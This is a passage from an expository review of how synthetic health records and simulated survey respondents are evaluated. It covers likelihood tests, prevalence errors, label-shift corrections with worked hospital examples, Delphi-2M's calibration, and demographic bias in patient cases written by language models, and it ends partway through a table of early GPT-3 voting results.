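A likelihood test needs no generated records. It estimates a model's cross-entropy from the probabilities the model assigns to real records it has not seen, and a higher likelihood means a lower cross-entropy. Lyu and colleagues report a cross-entropy of 0.630 nats per token for TWICE on held-out source records, compared with 2.98 for a model that uses only the previous token. This is equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 53% instead of 5%. Their comparison of TWICE's generated records with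 real patients also used only source patients.

Likelihood can be used to compare two models on the same records, but it is a poor measure of whether a new population resembles the source. The table shows how a perfect copy of the invented source population would score against four reference populations, one of which contains only young people with the usual 5% disease rate.

| | Source | Older target | Older, sicker target | Young people only |
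|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the share of old people | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| RMSLE for the disease alone | 0 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Best classifier accuracy | 50% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Density | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Coverage | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cross-entropy, bits per person (lower is better) | 1.10 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 0.61 |

The density and coverage figures assume k = 5, samples of equal size, and enough other measurements that each person's nearest neighbours belong to the same age group.

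Every measure except cross-entropy shows that the young population differs from the source. Cross-entropy is lower on the young population than on the population the generator copies perfectly. The wrong age mix adds 0.32 bits, but young people are mostly healthy and easy to predict, which reduces cross-entropy by more than that. Recording habits can also reduce it. If a hospital's system repeats an unchanged reading every hour, the repeats are easy to predict and raise the average likelihood per event.

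### Unfamiliar data with a higher likelihood

A generative model can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than data like its training set. Low likelihood is therefore not the reliable sign of unfamiliar data that researchers once hoped for. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), several types of image model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. In one type, this happened because the house-number images had similar average pixel values but varied less, so they sat near the middle of the distribution the model had learned. Reducing an image's contrast could raise its likelihood.

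The problem also affects models of DNA. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained models on bacterial DNA and found that the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether the species was in the training data. To correct for this, they trained a second model on randomly altered sequences, so that it learned mainly these background frequencies, and compared the two models' likelihoods.

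Nalisnick and colleagues proposed another remedy later in 2019, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Their test flags a batch of data if its average likelihood is unusually high or low. Given enough people, it would flag the young population above, whose cross-entropy of 0.61 bits is far from the source's 1.10. But a population of 83.5% healthy young people and 16.5% sick old people would pass, because its cross-entropy is also 1.10 bits, even though every old person in it has the disease, compared with one in five in the source.

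*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which unfamiliar populations might turn up. It also attributes the image results to errors in the models' estimated probabilities, which a better model might avoid. The young population shows that average likelihood can mislead even when those probabilities are exactly right.

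### Errors before any population difference

*Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) tested four generators on the population they were trained on. This reference population was a cohort of 50,000 adults simulated from Australian health statistics, so the researchers knew how every variable depended on the others. Two of the generators were a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a GAN combined with a variational autoencoder (VAE). The other two were a diffusion model, which turns random noise into records step by step, and a masked model, which starts from existing records and repeatedly replaces parts of them.

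Much of the output looked good when judged one variable at a time. When Kuo and colleagues divided the cohort into fifths by social deprivation, the prevalence of each disease was within about four percentage points of the reference in every fifth, for every generator. The generators reproduced the combination of age and deprivation much less accurately. Among people in their thirties, the diffusion model's share in the most deprived fifth was 53 percentage points too high. The GAN's share in that fifth was 10 to 12 points too low at every age.

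An error of a few tenths of a percentage point can also be large relative to the prevalence of a rare condition. Only 0.72% of the cohort has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In the GAN's records, its prevalence is about one point too low in every deprivation fifth, so most of the cases are missing.

Kuo and colleagues then fitted the same survival model to each dataset and compared the hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the rate of an event, here a heart attack, stroke or similar. A ratio above 1 means the characteristic is associated with higher risk.

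| | Reference | GAN | GAN with VAE | Masked model | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.75 | 2.08 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker | 1.52 | 1.64 | 1.41 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| Former smoker | 1.44 | 0.80 | 2.32 | 1.31 | 23.68 |

In the diffusion model's records, high blood sugar appears to halve the risk when it should double it. Checking blood sugar alone would not have raised much concern, because the median HbA1c was within 0.21 percentage points of the reference in every deprivation fifth. Checking age would have, because the median age in its records was 10 to 12 years too high in each fifth. The diffusion model therefore misrepresents individual variables as well as the relationships between them. The GAN comes closer to getting only the relationships wrong, with a blood-sugar effect near the reference but a reversed effect for former smokers.

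The GAN's data also had problems that the overall scores did not show. A risk model trained on its records had a calibration slope 0.048 away from the ideal value of 1 when applied to the whole reference cohort, slightly better than the 0.065 for a model trained on the reference data. Within the deprivation fifths, the GAN-trained model's slope was off by 0.15 to 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the reference model. Errors that average out in the overall score would therefore affect predictions in a target population with a different mix of deprivation.

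The masked model did best on most of these tests, but it had the advantage of starting from existing records. All the results come from one fairly simple simulated dataset, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of which generator to choose.

### Scores in other populations

A few groups have trained a generator on one population and measured how well its output fits another. Chang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Organ-Agents*, built a simulator in which separate language models predict the course of nine organ systems in intensive care. They trained it on patients from a hospital in Boston and tested it on 4,509 held-out patients from the same database, then on 22,689 patients from two hospitals in Tianjin, China. They scored it by the mean squared error between each patient's simulated and real measurements.

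In the Boston patients, the average error was below 0.16 for every organ system. In Tianjin it was 20–30% higher for the cardiovascular, respiratory and nervous systems. It rose less for the immune, coagulation and kidney systems, and hardly changed for the liver and metabolic systems. Chang and colleagues pooled the two Chinese hospitals, so their results don't show whether the error was higher at one than the other, or how much of the increase came from the patients rather than from differences in measurement.

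The test population also differed less from the source population than its location suggests. The researchers excluded about half of the 45,232 Tianjin patients they screened, most often because measurements were missing. After the exclusions, 47% of the Tianjin patients had sepsis, the same share as in the Boston cohort, so this test provides little evidence about the effect of a change in sepsis prevalence.

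Mean squared error measures how closely a simulation follows one patient, and it can conflict with fidelity. Suppose a patient's blood pressure could take many values tomorrow. A generator that samples from the correct distribution of those values will have, on average, twice the squared error of one that always outputs their mean, but the second generator's records would contain far too little variation.

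Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, trained a model called HealthFormer on more than 15,000 participants in the Human Phenotype Project, which collects unusually detailed measurements. They then tested the model without any adjustment in four outside cohorts, calculating the correlation between its predictions and the real values for each type of measurement.

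| Cohort | Types of measurement | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Project (source, held-out) | 338 | 0.518 |
| UK Biobank | 74 | 0.518 |
| NHANES, a US national health survey | 37 | 0.389 |
| Framingham Heart Study, US | 8 | 0.448 |
| PNP3, an Israeli nutrition trial | 29 | 0.695 |

Each median in the table covers a different set of measurements, and some measurements are much easier to predict than others, so the table doesn't establish that there was no loss in Britain or an improvement in the nutrition trial. A fairer comparison uses only the measurements that two cohorts share. Lutsker and colleagues did this for follow-up visits in UK Biobank and found correlations comparable to those in the source.

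Correlation also doesn't show whether predictions are consistently too high or too low. Adding 20 points to every blood pressure HealthFormer predicts would leave its correlation unchanged. The model's design can cause such errors, because it sorts each measurement into bins fixed by the training data and puts anything outside their range into the nearest bin. In a much sicker population, it would treat the most extreme values as if they were the most extreme values in the source population.

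Lutsker and colleagues did check levels in another test, which covered 41 treatment effects from published trials. For each, they generated artificial participants to match the trial's description of its patients, added the treatment to their records and compared the average predicted change with the published one. The direction was right every time, and 30 of the 41 predictions fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. Some misses were large. HealthFormer predicted that the statin rosuvastatin would lower LDL cholesterol by 25%, compared with 46% in the trial, and that ramipril would lower systolic blood pressure by 10%, compared with 2.4%. The researchers attribute the underestimates mainly to the source population, where few people had changes as large as those in trials, and partly to records that don't distinguish high-intensity statin treatment from moderate.

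None of these tests compares a full set of freely generated records with the records of an outside population. Jang and colleagues made that comparison with the Korean cancer data, but such comparisons appear to be rare.

### Implausible records and a wrong mix

Some errors are visible in a single record. A diagnosis code that doesn't exist is wrong in any population, and a program can find it without a reference sample. Such errors are now very rare in the best models. In the largest CoMET model, 0.011% of generated diagnoses and 0.0002% of laboratory results were invalid, and the rates fell as the models grew.

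Doctors can judge subtler kinds of implausibility. Chang and colleagues asked 15 critical-care physicians to rate simulated patients from Organ-Agents on a five-point scale, and the average ratings were 3.9 for realism and 3.7 for how well the organ systems fitted together. These ratings are evidence that individual simulations make medical sense, but not that the simulator produces each kind of patient in the right proportion. A physician who sees 30 convincing patients can't tell whether sepsis is twice as common among them as it should be.

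A wrong mix is visible only in the totals, because each record could belong to a real person in either population. In 100 records from a perfect copy of the invented source, about 8 people would have the disease, while a real sample of 100 from the older, sicker target would have 17 or 18. Removing odd-looking records does not correct the mix, and can make it worse if those records describe people with rare conditions. Similarly, no single long-term survivor of stage IV cancer in the Korean synthetic data looks like an error, and the problem appears only when the deaths are counted.

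## Prevalence: how base rates are inherited and distorted

The prevalence of a condition, also called its base rate, determines how many cases a hospital should expect and affects every individual risk estimate. Synthetic data can have the wrong prevalence because the source population's rate differed from the deployment population's, because the generator changed the rate while learning it, or because the user requested a different one. The source records may also be missing people who died or diagnoses that nobody entered, in which case even a perfect generator would learn a rate that differs from the source population's true rate.

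### Rates copied from the source

*Synthetic Hospital* bases its patients on questions for medical licensing exams, which favour instructive diseases. Circulatory diseases make up 9.6% of the diagnoses in the questions and 12.6% in the finished records, compared with 1.4% in the general population that Synthea simulates. Physicians reading one chart at a time could not notice this overrepresentation. They correctly distinguished artificial records from real ones 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

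A user who knows where the data came from can anticipate this kind of error more easily than errors that arise inside the generator.

### Rates distorted by the generator

Callender, Boyd and colleagues (2026) compared four generators in *SynthCraft*, using an AI assistant for making synthetic data. They trained each generator on data from about 2,900 participants in the US health survey NHANES and used it to generate a dataset of the same size.

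| | Real | ADS-GAN | CTGAN | Diffusion | PATE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a heart attack | 4.2% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Median age | 58 | 57 | 52 | 57 | 45 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 60.5% | 62.2% | 57.8% | 59.4% | 88.1% |
| Odds ratio for heart attack, per year of age | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The real data contain 122 people who reported a heart attack. If sampling noise were the only error, a synthetic dataset of the same size would usually contain between 101 and 143. The four generators produced 90, 77, 216 and 66. A population difference can't explain these errors, because the generators were trained on the same real data.

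PATE-GAN adds noise to provide a formal privacy guarantee, and its records were poor in most respects. The heart attack prevalence in CTGAN's records was more than a third too low, but a risk model trained on them had an AUROC of 0.797 on real participants, close to the 0.818 of a model trained on real data. The diffusion model's prevalence was far too high, and it also exaggerated the effect of age. In its records, being 20 years older multiplied the odds of a heart attack by about 10, compared with about 3 in the real data.

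More training data does not necessarily solve the problem. *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator trained on 80% of a cohort of 908,673 people with diabetes in Andalusia, Spain. On average, 7.8% of the people it generated did not have diabetes. The researchers discarded these records and other faulty ones, which together made up about 12% of the total. Women were generally over-represented in the records that remained.

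The generator's relative errors in prevalence were substantially larger for rare diagnoses, those affecting fewer than 5% of the cohort. Across all diagnoses, the root-mean-square relative error was 65%, even though real and synthetic prevalences had a correlation of 0.989. The correlation was high because it depends mainly on the common diagnoses.

Other fidelity scores were just as reassuring. One of them, 1 minus the total variation distance for each yes-or-no variable, had a median of 0.99. A generator that produced no cases of a disease with 1% prevalence would also score 0.99 on that disease.

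The researchers wanted to predict chronic kidney disease, but its prevalence differed more between the real and synthetic data than that of any other diagnosis, probably because they ended each patient's history at the kidney disease diagnosis. Models trained on the synthetic records still had an AUROC of 0.70 on real patients, compared with 0.73 for models trained on real records.

The errors also varied between training runs. Ortuño and colleagues trained the generator five times on the same data with different random seeds, then compared how the gap between women's and men's diagnosis rates changed with age. The gap followed the real pattern closely in one run but fluctuated implausibly in another, even though that other run had the best score of the five for associations between pairs of variables. Checking a single synthetic dataset therefore reveals little about the next one from the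 same method.

### Rates chosen by the user

Users often change a rate deliberately, usually to give a model more examples of a rare group. Callender and colleagues added synthetic records to the NHANES data until every ethnic group was the same size. Risk models trained on the enlarged data ranked people slightly worse than a model trained on the real data alone.

The mix of cases in a test set is also a choice, and it can greatly change how useful a model appears. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous change in the lining of the gullet. About 12% of the test images showed cancer or its immediate precursors. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920 on the test set. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the positive images,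 32% of the images it flagged were positive.

The organizers then resampled the test images to contain one positive for every 100 negatives, which is closer to routine practice. At the same 90% detection rate, only 3.5% of flagged images were truly positive. This was because the second test had far more negatives for every positive. The system wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the negatives in both tests, so it had not become worse at telling the two kinds of image apart.

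### Delphi-2M and the rates of UK Biobank

Delphi-2M, the generative event model trained on UK Biobank, learned its rates from data with missing deaths and uneven record-keeping. Its input is the sequence of a person's diagnoses, each with the age at which it first appeared, along with sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol use. It has 2.2 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model has.

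At any point in a history, the model gives each possible diagnosis, and death, a daily rate λ. The probability that event j comes next is its share of the total:

P(next event is j) = λⱼ / Σλᵢ

To simulate a future, a program draws a random waiting time for each possible event according to its rate and keeps the event that comes first. It adds that event to the history, updates the rates and repeats. During training, the developers inserted "no event" entries at random, about one every five years, so that the model could update its rates during long healthy periods.

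An event with a constant daily rate λ has a probability of 1 − exp(−365.25λ) of happening within a year. For example, a rate of one in 100,000 per day gives a yearly risk of 0.36%. Delphi-2M therefore predicts how common each disease should be, as well as who is most likely to get it.

Shmatko and colleagues report that, within UK Biobank, predicted rates closely matched the observed number of cases in five-year age bands. When they simulated people's lives from age 60, the overall disease rates at ages 70 to 75 were also close to the observed rates. Individual futures were much harder to predict. In the first simulated year, 17% of the predicted diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions based only on age and sex.

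A model that is well calibrated in UK Biobank has learned UK Biobank's rates, including the effects of volunteering and of enrolling only survivors. The survivor effect can be large for deadly diseases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people get a cancer at 50, and 60 of them die before a study enrols the survivors at 60. If nobody else dies, the study's records will include 40 cases among 9,940 people, a rate of 0.4% instead of 1%.

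Nobody in the data dies before enrolling, and UK Biobank recorded smoking, alcohol use and body mass at enrolment. A model could therefore learn that the appearance of these entries in a record causes deaths to begin. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues randomly moved the entries' dates by up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They think this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, alcohol and body mass in the model.

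Record-keeping distorts the rates too. UK Biobank combines participants' own reports with records from family doctors, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, but not every source is available for every person and period. If a person's hospital records are missing, they will seem never to have had the diseases that only hospitals record. One hospital diagnosis in the data means that the person has hospital records, so their other hospital diagnoses are more likely to appear.

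Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases found only in hospital records, it predicts rates about ten times as high, on average, for people whose history includes other hospital records. Hospitals supplied 93% of the diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, and the model predicts a rate eight times as high for people with any other hospital data. Some of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of it is an artefact of how UK Biobank assembled its data. Simulated lives will contain the same artefact, because the model draws them from these rates.

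### What the Danish test measured

Shmatko and colleagues tested the unchanged model on 1.93 million people in Denmark aged 50 to 80. They gave it each person's diagnoses up to the start of 2016, skipped a year, and compared its predictions with the diagnoses made in 2017. Its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in Britain. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country were usually easy to predict in the other, with a correlation of 0.76.

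These results are good evidence that the model can rank Danish patients almost as well as British ones. They do not show whether its predicted rates are accurate, because tripling every rate would leave the AUROC unchanged. The same limitation applies to the AUROC of 0.74 for the second version of the model, which was trained on 400,000 simulated lives.

The published article reports calibration for UK Biobank. Its methods section describes comparing predicted and observed rates in each tenth of the population for tests like the Danish one, but its main text does not report this comparison for the Danish data.

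There is reason to expect a discrepancy because the Danish diagnoses come from a national register of hospital admissions, while UK Biobank also includes family doctors' records and self-reports. A model that has learned to raise its predictions for people with hospital records might raise them for nearly every Dane with a diagnosis. Differences in coding or health could have the opposite effect, and AUROC would not measure the net effect.

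This matters for one use that Shmatko and colleagues suggest, adding up individual predictions to project how much disease a region or country will face. Such a projection depends entirely on the rates, whereas a doctor choosing which patients to examine first would need only the ranking.

### Adjusting risks to a known prevalence

If a model's predicted risks reflect the wrong prevalence, an analyst can sometimes correct them without retraining the model. The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the populations differ only in the proportion of people who are sick.

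Let π_S(k) and π_T(k) be the frequencies of outcome k in the source and target, and let P_S(k|x) be the probability that the model gives outcome k for a person with inputs x. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to P(x|k) × π_S(k). Under label shift, P(x|k) is the same in both populations, so the analyst can divide out the old frequency and multiply by the new one:

P_T(k|x) = P_S(k|x) · [π_T(k)/π_S(k)] / Σⱼ P_S(j|x) · [π_T(j)/π_S(j)]

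The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With only two outcomes, the formula is simpler in odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of target prevalence / odds of source prevalence)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes this problem for classifiers trained on data with unrealistic frequencies. Case-control studies are a common example, because researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* applies the formula to photographs of fungi, because the species people find depend on season, location and altitude.

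Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict a disease that 10% of its patients have. Certain findings occur in 27% of sick patients and 7% of healthy ones, and the model correctly assigns a 30% risk to patients with these findings. A second hospital uses the model, but only 2% of its patients have the disease.

| Per 10,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, with the findings | 270 | 54 |
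| Healthy, with the findings | 630 | 686 |
| Risk for patients with the findings | 30% | 7.3% |

The formula gives the same answer. The old odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The odds of the two prevalences are 0.111 and 0.0204, so the new odds are 0.43 × 0.0204/0.111 = 0.079, a probability of 7.3%. Without the correction, the second hospital would expect 222 cases among its 740 patients with the findings, when there are only 54.

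The correction is especially well suited to synthetic data whose prevalence the user chose. A generator set to produce half sick and half healthy people samples each group as it normally would, so only the frequencies change and label shift holds exactly. If a classifier trained on such data gives someone a 90% risk, the corrected risk at a prevalence of 2% is about 16%. The corrected risk is reliable only if the generator represents sick and healthy people accurately, and if each group looks the same in the target population as in the training population.

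When a generator distorts a prevalence by accident, the formula may correct only part of the error. Correcting for the excess of heart attacks in the diffusion model's NHANES records would lower a predicted risk from 20% to 12%, but the exaggerated effect of age would remain.

### Estimating the target's prevalence without diagnoses

A hospital adopting a model may have thousands of recent patient records but no confirmed diagnoses. Under label shift, it can estimate the prevalence from the model's predictions.

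Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, introduce the problem with a pneumonia classifier. It was trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, and in January it labels 5% of patients as positive. The classifier makes mistakes, so 5% is not the true prevalence. But if its error rates on sick and healthy people have stayed the same, the analyst can use them to estimate the true prevalence from that 5%.

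Let f be the share of target patients that a classifier flags, TPR the share of sick people it flags, and FPR the share of healthy people it flags. If π is the target's prevalence, then f = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

TPR and FPR come from source patients with known diagnoses, while f comes from target patients whose diagnoses are unknown. In the two-hospital example, a classifier that flags anyone with the findings has a TPR of 27% and an FPR of 7%. At the second hospital it flags 740 of 10,000 patients, or 7.4%. The estimated prevalence is therefore (7.4 − 7)/(27 − 7) = 2%, which is correct.

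With more than two outcomes, the error rates form a table called a confusion matrix. In the notation of *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), entry C_{j,i} is the probability that the classifier predicts j when the truth is i. Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the predicted frequencies gives the estimated true frequencies.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth as the samples grow if label shift holds, every outcome in the target also occurs in the source, and the confusion matrix has an inverse. With two outcomes, the last condition means only that the classifier flags sick and healthy people at different rates, which it can do even if it is inaccurate or badly calibrated.

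However, an inaccurate classifier makes the estimate much noisier. In the example, TPR and FPR differ by only 20 points, so any error in f causes an error five times as large in the estimated prevalence. With 10,000 target patients, chance alone gives f a standard error of about 0.26 points, which becomes 1.3 points in the estimated prevalence. An estimate of 2% would then be hard to distinguish from zero or from 4%. A classifier that flagged 90% of sick people and 7% of healthy people would reduce the standard error of the estimated prevalence to about 0.3 points.

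Errors in the source measurements matter just as much. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify small errors in it. If the first hospital had estimated an FPR of 7.5% instead of 7%, the second would calculate a prevalence of about −0.5%.

Several later methods try to control this. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes one that penalizes large changes from the source frequencies. *Plant recognition by AI* describes another that finds the frequencies that best explain the classifier's decisions, considering only frequencies that are at least zero and add up to 1.

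Saerens and colleagues proposed a different approach, which uses the predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions:

1. Start with the source's prevalence.
2. Adjust every target patient's risk to that prevalence with the formula above.
3. Average the adjusted risks and use the result as the new prevalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prevalence stops changing.

In the two-hospital example, the first pass lowers the estimate only from 10% to 9.6%, because the findings are weak evidence of disease. Further passes slowly bring it down to 2%. This procedure treats the model's outputs as true probabilities in the source, so it needs a well-calibrated model, which the method of Lipton and colleagues does not.

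### When the correction does harm

All of these methods fail if the populations differ by covariate shift. In the earlier example of young and old people, the disease affects 5% of the young and 20% of the old in both the source and the target. Prevalence rises from 8% to 12.5% only because a larger share of the target is old, so a model that predicts 5% for the young and 20% for the old is already right in the target.

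An analyst who knows the new prevalence and assumes label shift would multiply all the odds by 1.64. An old person's correct risk of 20% would become 29%, and a young person's correct risk of 5% would become 8%.

The analyst could notice this mistake without any diagnoses. Under label shift, the average of the corrected risks should equal the target's prevalence. Here half the target is old, so the corrected risks average 18.5%, well above the 12.5% that the analyst put into the formula. The uncorrected risks average exactly 12.5%. A wide gap shows that either the label shift assumption or the model is wrong, though a match would not prove that label shift holds.

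Estimating the prevalence from unlabelled records would produce a much larger error. Half of sick people in the source are old, compared with 17% of healthy people. In the target, half of all people are old. If the age distribution among sick people were the same in both populations, and likewise among healthy people, everyone in the target would have to be sick. The methods of Lipton and of Saerens rely on this assumption, so both would estimate a prevalence of 100%.

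The average-risk check cannot detect this error. Saerens and colleagues' procedure stops when the average adjusted risk equals the estimated prevalence, so the two agree whether or not the estimate is right. The check works only with a prevalence from an independent source, such as a disease registry.

The example is extreme because age is the only input, but it shows which kinds of input cause problems. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with prediction tasks where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with tasks where the inputs cause the outcome. Age and smoking affect the risk of disease, while a cough or a shadow on an X-ray results from the disease itself. Most health records contain both kinds of information, so neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Label shift is more plausible for a model that reads scans than for one that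 relies mainly on age and medical history.

### Patient cases written by language models

Teachers and researchers also use language models to write cases about fictional patients. These models learn from varied text, so the cases have no well-defined source population. Researchers have compared the cases with national statistics instead.

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, ran this test on GPT-4, then a leading model. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated it on two models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For each of 18 conditions, they used ten versions of a prompt that specified a patient in the United States, and ran each version 100 times per model. They compared the resulting 36,000 cases with published figures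 on who has each condition.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a racial group more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with the sexes more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients, in points | 15 | 44 | 31 |

The newer models therefore did no better overall, and they exaggerated the share of Black patients more. The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect because Docking and colleagues used its published results instead of rerunning it with their own prompts. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these results may not hold for current models.

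Docking and colleagues also read a small sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When choosing a patient's race or sex, the model wrote that the condition was "more prevalent in" some group, but it cited no figures. Such a statement can be true and still lead to the wrong mix of patients. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population and has three times everyone else's risk of a disease. Its members will be 25% of the patients, which is still a minority, so a model that picks someone from this group every time will greatly overrepresent it.

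A model that always generates the most typical patient also exaggerates real majorities. If 60% of people with a disease are women, every patient it generates with that disease will be a woman. This fits the results for sex, where both models consistently over-represented whichever sex has the condition more often.

Other tests found errors that this explanation does not cover. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese language models, found that the cases they wrote included too many patients who were male, Han Chinese, highly educated or well paid. In the hypertension cases that one model, Ernie, wrote, 79.2% of patients were men, compared with 42.4% nationally.

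Also in 2025, *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen, on 20 diseases. For 14 of the diseases, the proportion of women differed significantly from the real one in all seven models' records. Most models matched the real proportion only for pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect one sex. Two of the smallest models seemed less biased mainly because so many of their records were invalid.

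Changing the prompt may help, though the evidence is mixed. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review from November 2026, describes a study in which a model's self-prompting changed the racial mix of its cases but did not make it match real disease statistics. Another study suggested that asking for inclusive cases makes them more diverse. A more diverse set can still have the wrong proportions, since equal numbers from every group would misrepresent most diseases.

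Taking the proportions from real data is more direct. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, also from November 2026, builds its cases from national records of people seeking medical help. None of the earlier language-model studies it discusses had tried to match the patients of a whole population.

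## Language models as simulated survey respondents

The kind of language model that writes cases about fictional patients can also be prompted to answer an opinion survey as a described person would. Pollsters are interested in these simulated respondents because real ones are hard to reach. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026), Morris, Leff and Enns estimate that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them. Simulated respondents cost very little and are always available.

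### From a profile to an estimate of opinion

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method with OpenAI's GPT-3 and named it silicon sampling. It works like this:

1. Write a real person's characteristics into the prompt as a short profile, such as a conservative, upper-class white man who strongly supports the Republicans.
2. Ask the survey question, and record the model's answer or the probability it gives to each possible answer.
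3. Repeat this for thousands of profiles and pool the answers, as a pollster would with real ones.

Argyle and colleagues took their profiles from the American National Election Studies (ANES). To simulate votes, they listed up to ten characteristics, including race, age, ideology and party, and ended the text with "In 2016, I voted for". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two candidates' names as the next words.

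If B is a person's background and V is their vote, the overall vote is

P(V) = Σ P(V|B) P(B)

Without profiles, the language model supplies both probabilities in this sum. Silicon sampling takes P(B) from the survey and only P(V|B) from the model. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model getting P(V|B) right.

*Survey Response Generation* (2025), which used American and German surveys, reports that how well a model's answers matched individual people's real answers varied strongly with the method of collecting them. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), one model replied freely and a second sorted the replies into answer categories. Its sorting agreed only moderately well with an expert's (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect), which adds another source of error.

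### An unrecorded source population

Researchers can compare UK Biobank's participants with the rest of Britain because they know who the participants are. They can't do this for the people who wrote a language model's training text, because the text rarely identifies them. The text comes largely from the internet, whose users do not represent most populations of interest, as Argyle and colleagues point out. The amount written in favour of an opinion is also a poor guide to how many people hold it.

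Developers then adjust the model using people's judgements of its answers. According to Tigre and Souto, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models adjusted this way gave answers closer to the opinions of liberal, well-educated, higher-income and nonreligious Americans. They could not find out who had supplied the judgements.

Without a record of the source population, an analyst cannot calculate its distance from the target population or check their overlap. The analyst can measure only the total gap between simulated and real answers, and cannot separate generator error from population difference. If simulated Republicans answer differently from real ones, the training text may misrepresent Republicans, or the model may have learned the text badly.

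Comparing a model's simulated answers with real survey results can mislead if the model has already seen those results, because a model that has memorized one survey may be no help in predicting another. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, whose training data ran to October 2023, to predict answers to a 2022 survey, and could not rule out that the training data included summaries of the survey.

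### Wrong people and wrong answers

The mix of respondents in a simulated panel can differ from that of the target population, which corresponds to the covariate term of the earlier decomposition. Even when the mix is right, the simulated answers can differ from those that real people with the same characteristics would give, which corresponds to the concept term.

Suppose 60% of young people and 30% of old people support a new tax, and a town has equal numbers of each. Overall support is 45%. A panel that is 80% young will put it at 54%, even if every answer is realistic. Writing the town's real ages into the prompts fixes this. But suppose the model also exaggerates the difference between the generations:

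| | Young | Old | Town that is half young | Town that is one-fifth young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 60% | 30% | 45% | 36% |
| Simulated support | 70% | 20% | 45% | 30% |

In the first town the two errors cancel, so a pollster who checked only the total would find no error. In the older town the same simulated people are six points off, even though their ages are again correct. A demographic profile specifies whom the model should imitate, but it doesn't ensure that the model accurately predicts what such people think.

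Profiles may not help much. Tigre and Souto cite a 2026 study by Taday Morocho and colleagues, who tested profiles on more than 70,000 answers from the World Values Survey. Overall accuracy barely improved, and the effects were concentrated in a few questions and in rare groups. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that simulated opinions tended to move further from real ones as the language model wrote more of the profile.

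### Early results with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Argyle and colleagues' results were impressive, particularly for a model released in 2020. The correlations in this table are tetrachoric correlations between people's reported votes and their simulated ones. They treat each yes-or-no choice as the visible result of an underlying leaning.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican vote, real | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
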